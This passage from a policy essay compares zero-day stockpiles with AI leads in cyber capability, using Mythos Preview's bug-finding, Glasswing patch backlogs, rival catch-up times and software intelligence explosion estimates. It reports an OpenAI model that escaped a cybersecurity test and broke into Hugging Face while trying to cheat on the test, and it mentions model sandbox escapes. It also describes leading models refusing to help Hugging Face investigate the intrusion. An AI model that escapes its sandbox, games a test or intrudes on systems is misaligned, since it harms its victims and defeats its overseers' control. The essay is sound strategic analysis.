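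The grid attacks are weaker evidence for the trade-off than they first appear. The 31 months include the 19 that Sandworm spent on the first attack. If only the 12 months between the two attacks are counted, the more ambitious attack was also the faster one. In Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets says that Sandworm improved as it came to understand Ukraine's power grids. The trade-off may well hold for any single operation, but a group that keeps attacking the same kind of target can improve on all three counts.

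It is also hard to tell whether the mistake with the addresses came from a trade-off or from bad luck, since it might have happened in a less ambitious attack too. Maschmeyer says that an operation with high speed, intensity and control would count against the theory, and found none among five Russian operations in Ukraine. But five operations by one country against another, four of them by the same group, are a small sample.

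The Viasat attack came closer to escaping the trade-off than the grid attacks did. It disabled tens of thousands of modems at almost exactly the planned time. According to CyberScoop, the security scholar Thomas Rid thought it had needed less preparation than people assumed. One reason may be that Viasat's network already had a central system for sending commands to modems, so the attackers didn't need to break into each one or learn how to run a power station. The attack also disconnected German wind turbines. If that was unintended, the attackers had less control over where the damage fell.

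Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, argues that attacks like this, which reach many targets in one operation, are more useful than Maschmeyer allows. Healey also thinks states have held back so far and might achieve more if they took greater risks. One example is Nitro Zeus, an American plan to disable Iran's air defences, communications and power grid if war broke out.

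Maschmeyer (2022) replies in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that greater scale brings a greater risk of losing control, whatever the stakes. A bomb's explosive power doesn't depend on the victim's software, and the bomb still works if the victim knows it is coming. A cyberattack has neither advantage, so it becomes less attractive as the goal becomes more important and urgent. The United States never carried out Nitro Zeus, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

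### A better-prepared attacker

One failed invasion is weak evidence about what a better-prepared attacker could do. According to an article in The Hill, future aggressors might learn from Russia's mistakes and coordinate their cyber and conventional attacks better.

Ukraine was also an unusual victim. The Baker Institute points out that Ukraine's initial defence relied heavily on older weapons that depended less on networks. An army that uses satellite links to aim its artillery and direct its drones could suffer much more if it lost those links. Ukraine had also been dealing with Russian cyberattacks for eight years, which must have taught it something about restoring systems.

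Better preparation has difficulties too, because hidden access to many networks, like a large stock of secret flaws, is unlikely to survive intact until the war begins. The attacker can prepare spares, but each additional break-in gives the victim another chance to discover the plan. Postponing the invasion by a few months, perhaps because of the weather or a diplomatic crisis, makes the problem worse.

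Some evidence suggests that a well-timed cyberattack can support a military operation. In *The End of the Gray Zone*, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) cite Russia's 2008 war in Georgia and the American operation in Venezuela, during which Caracas briefly lost power as US forces moved in. They note that the attacker was much stronger in both cases and that the cyberattack only supported the troops, although they expect AI to loosen these limits. Both cases fit Gartzke's prediction that cyberattacks would mostly help strong states against weak ones. In Caracas, the power had to stay off only long enough for special forces to get in, whereas in Ukraine, Russia was trying to conquer a country of about 40 million people.

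## Claude Mythos Preview and how long its lead lasted

Russia's hidden access to Viasat worked against one company's network and was gone after a morning. In spring 2026, Anthropic had a much more general advantage. Its AI model Claude Mythos Preview could find zero-days in almost any software, and for about two weeks no other company had released anything comparable. Anthropic's lead in AI was therefore also a lead in finding zero-days, and there is enough public information to date it.

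Anthropic's earlier models could find flaws but were poor at exploiting them. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. Anthropic then spent about $4,000 having the model try several hundred times to turn its findings into exploits. Two attempts worked, and only in a test environment without some of a modern browser's defences. The company thought this gave defenders an advantage but doubted it would last very long.

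On 7 April, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

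Anthropic didn't release the model to the public. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, that would use the model to search for flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and health care.

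For many flaws that still had no fix, Anthropic published only a *hash*, a short code computed from the details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the code, but once the details are published, anyone can check that they produce the same code, which proves that Anthropic had them when it published the hash. Most of the findings had no fix at first. Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* puts the share still undefended on 7 April at 99 percent.

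### What the model did for Firefox

Mozilla has published the most detail about its results. Its engineers had already built a system that ran many copies of Opus 4.6 at once and assigned each one file to search for flaws. A copy that flagged a possible flaw had to write a test that triggered it, which eliminated most false alarms. When Mozilla received Mythos Preview, it could put the new model into the same system.

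Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Across all its April releases, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. At 25 a month, that many fixes would have taken about 17 months. More than 100 people contributed code.

Mythos Preview wasn't responsible for the whole increase. Of the 423 flaws, 271 were credited to Mythos Preview and 41 were reported by outsiders. About a third of the remaining 111 also came from Mythos Preview, bringing its total to roughly 308, while another third came from other AI models and the rest from older methods. Monthly fixes had already risen to between 60 and 70 in February and March, before Mozilla announced any results from the new model, and Mozilla credits its better search system as well as better models.

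One of the flaws was 15 years old and another was 20, so many rounds of human and automated searching had missed them. An intelligence agency with a few Firefox exploits in reserve could have lost several of them that month, and it could not have predicted this from RAND's yearly loss rates.

A high-severity flaw doesn't necessarily let an attacker into someone's computer. Mozilla gives that rating to certain kinds of crash without checking whether an attacker could use them, and an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get through the browser's layers of defence. The model failed to get through some of those layers. Researchers had previously escaped from Firefox's protected area by tampering with objects that other parts of the browser rely on, and Mozilla had then made those objects unchangeable. The model repeatedly tried this route and failed, according to Mozilla's logs.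 A change like that also protects against flaws nobody has found yet, which a patch for a single flaw can't do.

Mozilla said it hadn't found every flaw in Firefox, and the Epoch AI experiment that autumn confirmed this. A weaker model attacked the newest versions using a zero-day that all this searching had missed.

### How many findings stayed unpatched

Mozilla employs engineers to fix its browser, but much of the internet also depends on open-source software whose *maintainers*, the people who look after the code, are often volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and publishes running totals of reports and patches. The early figures are on the Openwall security mailing list (Openwall, 2026), and the latest are on Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

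| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Anthropic's models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month between those dates. At that rate, they would need almost four years to deal with the 4,458 reports still open in November. Some reports are wrong, and maintainers will decide that others don't matter, but even half the backlog would take nearly two years. New reports were also arriving much faster than patches.

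The bottleneck is the time people need to check and patch flaws. Anthropic's May progress report, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and that some asked the company to send reports more slowly. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 of the reviewed findings on to maintainers. It had also sent out 3,225 reports without this review.

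Some of the confirmed findings that Anthropic hadn't reported were probably duplicates, but the company says many are real flaws it hasn't had the capacity to report. It therefore has something close to a stockpile, although it wants to disclose the flaws. If the list were stolen, as the NSA's EternalBlue exploit was, the thief could use it regardless of why Anthropic had kept it.

The security company VulnCheck views the project much less favourably. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of all flaws published in 2026, and only 217 fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why VulnCheck's count of fixes is lower than Anthropic's 629. VulnCheck counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's figure includes every patch it knows of, even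 if the maintainer never replied to the report. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

Some of the criticism is fair. Anthropic's headline accuracy figure of 94.2 percent applies only to the findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17 percent of the total. According to an analysis that VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5 percent of the flaws as high or critical in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, spent hours checking five flaws that Anthropic had called confirmed and confirmed only one, which was of low severity.

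VulnCheck also argues that the flaws can't be very dangerous, since attackers are known to have exploited only 2 of the 442. That is 0.45 percent, about twice the 0.23 percent that Google's analysts found among all flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. Two cases are too few to support a conclusion either way. A successful project would also produce a low number, because the aim was to fix flaws before attackers used them.

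VulnCheck's most useful figure for the zero-day comparison is the number of findings that Anthropic had marked as duplicates, which rose from 2 to 1,670 between 8 September and 2 November. VulnCheck thinks other people found and fixed many of these flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, which would be rediscovery on a large scale. The duplicates make up 4 percent of all findings, but 23 percent of the 7,349 listed in the public ledger. Part of the jump may reflect late bookkeeping, since Anthropic updates the ledger in batches, and some duplicates may be flaws that its own models found twice.

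The partners probably fixed far more flaws than the open-source totals suggest, but outsiders can't check. A company like Microsoft that repairs its own product doesn't have to announce who or what found the problem. By late May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, 400 of them at the internet company Cloudflare. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives a later total of at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities from April to July. Only some partners answered the survey behind that figure, and it counts flaws found, whether or not they were fixed.

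### When rivals caught up

Goldstein wrote in April that OpenAI was reportedly about six months behind Anthropic. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the Mythos Preview announcement. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counts both models among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen. That is hard to reconcile with a six-month gap, though it doesn't mean the two models are equal.

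By August, OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was about level with Mythos 5, Anthropic's successor to Mythos Preview. The comparison comes from the Chinese company Z.ai, which announced its own GLM 5.3 on 14 August and published these scores in *GLM-5.3*:

| Test | GLM 5.2 (June) | GLM 5.3 (August) | Anthropic's model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, percent of 1,507 tasks | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
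| ExploitBench, average score on 41 tasks | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 with a six-hour limit | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

Z.ai's table lists a CyberGym score for Fable 5, Anthropic's public model, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* and eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* attribute the same score to Mythos 5.

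GLM 5.3 finished first on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities. It beat Anthropic's model by 0.7 points, or about 11 tasks, which could easily be chance. CyberGym also no longer separates the best models well. Anthropic noticed in late 2025 that its models were close to solving the whole test, and Opus 4.8, an older public model, scored 78.1 in Z.ai's comparison. When all the scores are near the top, a model can match the leader's score while being much less capable.

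ExploitBench is more demanding because the model has to develop exploits for real vulnerabilities. GLM 5.3 more than doubled GLM 5.2's score but was still almost 24 points behind Anthropic's model. Z.ai made this improvement by giving GLM 5.2 more practice on tasks such as finding flaws, without training a new base model. A follower can move quickly when it only has to improve the later stages of training. GLM 5.3, for example, came out about two months after GLM 5.2.

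The length of Anthropic's lead therefore depends on the rival and the skill. OpenAI had a strong competing model after about two weeks. Z.ai matched Anthropic on one test of finding flaws after four months, but still hadn't caught up at exploiting them. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, which looks too long for OpenAI but could be about right for the rest.

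Z.ai's model also mattered because the company intended to let anyone download it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, and gave access only to selected security partners during that time. Two weeks is about how long a maintainer needs to patch one serious flaw that Mythos Preview has found, but much less than the median of 107 days that owners take to install an ordinary patch, according to Moody's. Z.ai also acknowledged that it would have no control over the model after the release. The download page later showed 410,074 downloads in one month, although that figure includes repeat downloads and doesn't measure use.

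In May 2026, more than three months before GLM 5.3's weights came out, Google reported the first attacker it had seen with a zero-day exploit that it believed someone had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it on a large scale, according to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, but Google found the exploit first and may have prevented the attack. One case doesn't show how common this is, but it is a reminder that an attacker doesn't need the best model, only one good enough to find a flaw in something that many people use.

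### How to measure a lead

A common way to measure a lead is to find the leader's first model that did as well as the follower's newest one. If the leader's public models first score 50 on a test in January and 70 in June, and the follower's newest model scores 50 in July, the follower is six months behind by this measure. This doesn't show when the follower will reach 70, which is what the leader would most like to know.

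AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* applied this method in July 2026 with two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those for people with some technical background to those for experts with ten years' experience. GLM 5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The second used simulated company networks, where a model had to carry out a whole attack by itself. On the network that AISI describes in most detail, an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM 5.2 got about as far on that network as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

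AISI concludes that open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind in cyber ability, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released in the first nine months of 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also have no defenders. The study can't show how fast followers will match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, because neither of the two open-weight models it tested had matched them.

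Epoch AI combined several cyber tests into an index and found that GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models. By this measure, the Chinese model, which seemed to have matched Anthropic in August, was level with the best models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. If the lag stays the same, an open-weight model should match Mythos Preview in October or November 2026.

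| Measured by | Followers | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | open-weight models, January to September 2025 | cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | the best open-weight models in mid-2026 | cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM 5.3 | cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | open-weight models, since January 2026 | general | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, since 2023 | general | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

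The two general figures are compatible. The figure for China is an average over about three years, and a country can keep its best models closed. The four-month figure for open-weight models covers only the first part of 2026. Because both are averages, a developer that plans around a seven-month lead might get four months or fourteen.

A lead can also look different in months than in scores. Epoch AI's four-month figure corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI more than eight months to achieve. Leading models improve in jumps, so a follower can match a model within a few months of its release and still be far behind the newest one.

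### Why the real lead may be longer

Lags tend to be longer on private tests, whose questions aren't published. A public test's questions and answers can get into the training data, or a developer can keep adjusting a model until it scores well. Tests that use old vulnerabilities clearly have this problem, because descriptions of the flaws and their fixes are on the internet. When Opus 4.6 reproduced many old Firefox flaws, Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model had read about them in training, so it had the model search for new ones instead.

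Leaders can also benefit from public questions, so this doesn't necessarily make the lag look shorter. It does if followers depend more on well-known tests, perhaps because less famous companies use high scores to attract users. A bigger developer also has more paying customers whose real problems it can learn from, which may help more on questions nobody has seen.

Private testing can bias results against open-weight models. A tester who wants to keep the questions secret may avoid the developer's own service and run the model through another company, which may not run it as well. AISI used other providers for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them because it didn't try to get the best possible performance from each one.

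Outsiders can't see the part of a lead that comes from unreleased models. In the earlier example, if the leader had a private model that scored 50 the previous October, the follower is nine months behind, but outsiders will still measure six. Many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before it was announced, and OpenAI must also have had GPT-5.5 for some time before releasing it. So the real gap could be well above or below the 16 days between the two announcements, and nobody outside the companies can tell which.

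Restricting a model has a similar effect if testers can't access it. Their comparison then starts when the leader's public models reach the same level, perhaps months later. AISI has tested Mythos Preview, but many other evaluators depend on models that anyone can buy.

### What Anthropic kept

Patching a flaw is a lasting gain as long as users install the patch, but Anthropic doesn't get most of the benefit. When Mythos Preview helps fix Linux or Firefox, it protects Chinese users as much as American ones. The patch also disables exploits of that flaw that any government had been saving, including the American government. A state trying to get ahead of a rival would value such a patch quite differently from a copy of the rival's secrets.

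Rivals' progress cost Anthropic much less than a patch costs an intelligence agency, since Mythos Preview still worked and Anthropic kept improving its models. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that a version released in November was better again at finding flaws. By then Z.ai was trying to catch a model that Anthropic had already replaced. (Whether a lead can keep growing in this way is a separate question.)

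In October, Anthropic started offering its strongest models to more security teams, with three levels of access. It had lost part of its reason for restricting the models, but it says it widened access because its safeguards had improved. In a test of 50 hacking tasks on Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for teams with the lowest level of access, and none for teams approved to carry out simulated attacks.

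Such safeguards can hurt defenders. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI's models had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face investigated, the leading American models refused to help, so the company used GLM 5.2.

The most abrupt interruption came in June, when the US government restricted access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 one day before Z.ai released GLM 5.2, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. Government restrictions like these can keep customers from benefiting from an AI company's technical lead while foreign rivals catch up, even though they don't take away the lead itself.

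A shrinking lead mostly harms people whose software is still unpatched. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in Linux. If those models can find a flaw that has been in Anthropic's queue since May, anybody who downloads them can find it too.

### If the holder had attacked

Anthropic spent its window on the slowest part of the work. It had to check each finding, report it, wait for a patch and then hope that people installed it. An attacker could have skipped all of that. On 7 April, a hostile owner of Mythos Preview would have had thousands of serious flaws, nearly all unpatched, across every major operating system and browser. No other known case comes as close to the collection of exploits that Mitre's "splendid first cyber strike" would need.

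Those findings are still far from an actual strike, since most were flaws rather than finished exploits. Even in Xiao and colleagues' simplified Firefox test, Mythos Preview exploited only 8 of 18 known flaws. It has completed AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, but nobody was defending those networks. The Stuxnet attackers needed years to learn about their target and get someone inside, and Glasswing provides no evidence about how much of that a model could do.

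The defensive record does help to estimate how long an attacker's window might last. The window stays open after defenders get an equally good model, because they still have to find the flaw, fix it and install the fix. Suppose they get the model four months after the attacker and find a particular flaw on the first day. If the maintainer takes two weeks to write a patch and the owner takes Moody's median of 107 days to install it, the attacker has had about eight months, twice the length of the lead. Anything the attacker planted on the machine could remain there even longer, as happened on the Exchange servers.

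The estimate assumes that defenders find the flaw immediately, which favours them, and that the attacker stays unnoticed for eight months, which favours the attacker. Using hundreds of new exploits at once would almost certainly set off a search, and the victims would then patch much faster than usual. An attacker who chose ten important targets might keep the full eight months, but that would be espionage on a familiar scale with better tools.

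Glasswing's figures also can't rule out that somebody used the model to attack. Anthropic said in April that it was discussing the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with US officials, but it hasn't published what came of those talks. If an intelligence agency had used Mythos Preview to break into foreign networks, it would have had reason to keep quiet, and the number of flaws Anthropic reported to maintainers would be the same.

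## Whether an AI lead differs from a stock of exploits

Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with its models and could have repeated the scan the next day. The agency in the Harbour example broke into a ministry and lost its exploit within a year. Whether using a capability risks losing it affects when a leader should act. An AI lead also has more uses than an exploit, ends differently, and may grow before it ends.

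### Using a model doesn't use it up

In Axelrod and Iliev's timing model, an exploit is worth holding back only if using it makes it more likely to stop working, so that its stealth (*S*) is lower than its persistence (*P*). Running an AI model privately doesn't bring a rival any closer to building one, so *S* is about equal to *P*. The leader should then use its lead all the time. (Axelrod and Iliev don't discuss AI leads, so this is an inference from their formula and not one of their findings.)

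Suppose a rival has a 13 percent chance of catching up each month, so the lead lasts seven or eight months on average, and a die roll sets each month's stakes at 1 to 6 points. With the same yearly discount as before, the lead is worth about 25 points to a leader who uses it every month and about 7 to one who uses it only on a 6. Even if using the lead raised that month's risk to 23 percent, the leader should hold back only on a 1.

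Waiting for a better model is not worthwhile either. A leader that uses its model in March can still use a stronger one in September, and computing time left idle in March is lost.

Some uses do shorten a lead, though. A company that sells access to its model lets competitors study its answers and train on them. The zero-days a model finds expire like any others. A surprise attack on a whole country would work at most once, since the victim would start disconnecting systems and looking for intruders. The advice to act constantly therefore suits research, patching and quiet spying much better than it suits a first strike.

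A leader might want to save such a strike for a serious crisis, as a state can with an exploit that lasts 6.9 years. But if a serious enough crisis comes once in ten years, the chance that one begins in a given seven months is about 6 percent. The leader would probably have to create the occasion itself or do without the strike.

Maschmeyer, who proposed the trade-off between speed, intensity and control, describes a similar temptation in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*. Once defenders' AI can learn to recognise an attacker's methods from one operation to the next, the attacker may prefer to put everything into a single massive attack. He thinks such an attack would also carry the greatest risk of losing control.

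### One flaw or many kinds of work

The Harbour exploit only gets its holder into Harbour. An AI model can look for flaws in any program it can read or run, write the exploits, sort through stolen documents and do work unrelated to hacking. Just Security describes future hacking agents that could do the work of an entire organisation and attack a whole sector at once, such as banks or energy companies. They might leave small AI models on the machines they break into, to make decisions without contacting the attacker.

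An AI model is more like BUSBY, the group that sold exploits, than like any one of its exploits. BUSBY kept finding new exploits for 14 years as its old ones expired. But a thief couldn't copy the skills of BUSBY's staff, whereas someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities at once.

This makes an AI lead much more useful than a stockpile, but it doesn't put the leader ahead at everything. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects AI to advance unevenly, so that neither the United States nor China ever faces a rival with an absolute advantage. He thinks many of the benefits will take years to arrive even where AI helps a lot, because scientists have to check discoveries and factories have to make things.

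*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) divides the competition into five races, as other RAND researchers had proposed. Countries compete to develop the most advanced AI, to use it throughout their economies, to dominate the world market for it, to apply it in their armed forces and intelligence agencies, and to avoid a large-scale disaster. The seven-month American lead measures only the first race.

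Maschmeyer doubts that AI will help even state hackers much. He argues that attackers need creativity and deception, which AI models are bad at, while defenders need to recognise patterns quickly, which models are good at. His main example is the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. It carried out 17,600 actions within four days, and he says Hugging Face's own AI agents detected it almost at once.

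That is weak evidence about spies, because the model was trying to cheat on a test and nobody had told it to stay hidden. An intelligence agency could limit how often its AI agents act and have experienced people choose the targets. The agency would lose some speed, as Maschmeyer says, but it might still get far more done than it could without AI.

### What a rival's model does for the victims

A rival's equally good model, unlike a patch, leaves the victims' software as vulnerable as before and gives them one more possible attacker.

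RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes a scenario in which a competitor catching up makes matters worse. Participants first faced criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for cyberattacks. In the second round, a competitor released an open-weight model with the same abilities and few safety limits. Governments had been able to put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but that was now useless.

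Diffusion also reaches people who couldn't have attacked anyone before. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with people at offensive tasks. Because simpler tests are now too easy for the agents, the paper calls for future tests to include defenders who fight back. Until such tests exist, it's hard to tell how many novices could succeed against a well-run network.

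A state that fears domination by the leader is in a different position from a hospital that fears ransomware, because the state can use its own model to find flaws in its networks, hunt for the leader's implants and threaten to retaliate. A model equal to the leader's restores much of the balance between the two governments, even if the hospital then faces two sets of attackers.

For most other organisations, the danger decreases when they adopt AI for defence, which may be long after a rival has caught up. Maschmeyer expects attackers to benefit in the short term, because many organisations manage security mainly by complying with slow and expensive rules. Small and medium-sized companies are likely to be the easiest targets. In the long run, he expects defenders to gain the advantage, especially large ones with a lot of data on past attacks.

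### How AI research could widen a lead

Unlike a stockpiled exploit, an AI lead might grow over time, because AI models can do AI research. The leader's models could find ways to build better models, which would then be better researchers, and a rival with weaker models would fall further behind. If this happens, the zero-day comparison fails on its most important point, that the advantage is short-lived.

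Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) tries to put numbers on the argument. It starts from the moment when an AI company can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. Forethought, a research organisation, estimates how much progress the company would make from better software alone, with no new chips:

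- There is a 60 percent chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year.
- There is a 40 percent chance of fitting it into four months.
- There is a 20 percent chance of fitting ten years of progress into one year.

A "year of progress" here means a year of progress at the recent rate. Forethought attributes half of that progress to more computing power and half to better software. In this scenario, software alone must supply all the progress, so making three years of progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as it has recently. Forethought's median estimate for the initial speed-up is a factor of 8, with a range from 2 to 32.

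The calculation depends heavily on how well extra researchers can make up for a fixed number of chips. In Forethought's model, the research input *R* depends on labour *L* and computing power for experiments *C*:

*R* ∝ *L*<sup>α</sup> *C*<sup>1−α</sup>

The pace of software progress is proportional to *R*<sup>λ</sup>. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. With *C* fixed, 900 times as much labour makes progress 900<sup>αλ</sup> times as fast. With illustrative values of 0.6 for λ and 0.5 for α, progress is 7.7 times as fast, close to Forethought's median.

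Suppose the leader reaches this point seven months before its rival. The table shows how far ahead the leader would be when the rival gets there, if the pace stayed constant until then.

| α | Pace of software progress | Overall pace, without new chips | Leader's head start when the rival automates its research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.3 times | 1.1 times | 8 months of progress |
| 0.5 | 7.7 times | 3.8 times | 27 months of progress |
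| 0.8 | 26 times | 13 times | 92 months of progress |

If experiments matter most (α = 0.2), automation hardly changes the lead. In the bottom row, the rival would be behind by almost eight years of progress at the old pace.

The rival's research would then speed up too. If it followed exactly the same path as the leader's, it would reach each level of ability seven months after the leader did. The lead would stay at seven months, but in the middle row the gap in ability would be almost four times as large as before. An attacker cares about the gap in ability, so a steady seven-month lead could be falsely reassuring.

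Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on a second quantity, *r*, the returns to software research. The time needed to double the quality of the software changes with each doubling by a factor of

2<sup>αλ(1/*r* − 1)</sup>

If *r* is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. Forethought's median estimate of *r* is 1.2. With αλ = 0.3, that makes each doubling about 3 percent shorter than the one before. If *r* were 0.8, each would take 5 percent longer than the one before. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration after the initial speed-up at about 60 percent.

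Forethought also assumes that software can improve only so much on a given number of chips, and that progress slows near that limit. The leader would get there first, and its rival would then catch up. So in this model, even a lead that grows enormously ends eventually, unless something the leader does in the meantime stops the rival.

### Reasons a lead might not grow

The main doubt is about computing power. Forethought assumes in its formula that more labour can always partly replace experiments, but perhaps 900 times as many researchers would mostly wait for their turn on the chips. Interviews for *AI 2027*, a forecast that Forethought cites, suggest otherwise. AI researchers guessed that with a tenth of the computing power per person they would work only 40 percent more slowly, but automation in Forethought's scenario would cut each researcher's share several hundredfold. Ege Erdil and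 Matthew Barnett, two sceptics, doubt that software would improve by more than a factor of ten in this way, which is about one year of recent progress.

A chip shortage limits how much the leader can do with automated researchers, but it doesn't necessarily help the follower, because a Chinese developer with fewer chips than an American one would be limited even more.

The leader may also choose to slow down. Forethought assumes that the company never pauses to check whether its systems are safe or to let people understand what the AI researchers have done. A company that does pause loses some of its lead.

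Imitation also helps followers, who can train on a leader's answers, read its publications and hire its staff. A leader can make this harder by keeping its best models and methods to itself, but it then earns less from customers. Theft could end the lead more abruptly, since a thief with the weights of an automated researcher could start the same feedback loop on its own chips.

### Signs of faster progress in 2026

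In November 2026, OpenAI published the *pretraining loss* of its models going back to 2022. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The data cover only the first stage of training, before the company teaches the model to solve problems or follow instructions. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Until early 2026, the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

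One would expect a jump like this if AI had begun to speed up AI research, but there is a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then caught up all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model released around the time of the jump as the result of two years of research. If gw is right, the seven-fold rate won't last.

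Loss is also a poor measure of what a finished model can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general ability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and says one drawback of using loss to set limits on AI development is that it leaves out this stage.

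Indexes of ability show nothing like a seven-fold acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke its trend when two such indexes did not. METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output, which might explain the discrepancy.

METR found that Anthropic's progress on an index of ability has accelerated by a factor of 1.9 since October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI probably caused much of the acceleration but has no decisive evidence. METR's *Notes* cite Anthropic's statement that its staff merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa infers from this that individual researchers are plausibly more than twice as productive.

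*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, offers a different reading. OpenAI pulled ahead in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length and its pace of progress roughly doubled. Anthropic caught up after its own pace doubled in late 2025. The blogger suspects that both companies got the same one-off benefit from reinforcement learning, about a year apart.

If so, a recent speed-up gave one company a lead and then reached its rival, which is closer to diffusion than to a growing lead. This doesn't rule out a growing lead later, because Forethought's estimate starts from the full automation of AI research, and a roughly twofold speed-up with people still involved is well short of that.

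### Turning a lead into power over a rival

Mitre's "splendid first cyber strike" would turn a temporary lead into a lasting advantage by destroying the rival's ability to strike back. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, gives three reasons why cyberattacks have almost never had large and sustained effects: attackers couldn't predict the results with confidence, they had to work within complicated secrecy rules, and they had too few experts to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale.

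Sulmeyer expects AI to help most by easing the shortage of experts, and thinks this will make cyberattacks much more useful strategically. This is the best reason to doubt that Stuxnet and the Ukrainian power cuts are a good guide to future attacks. Those attackers spent years on a single plant or grid partly because they had few people who could do the work. A state with thousands of expert AI agents could prepare attacks on many plants at once.

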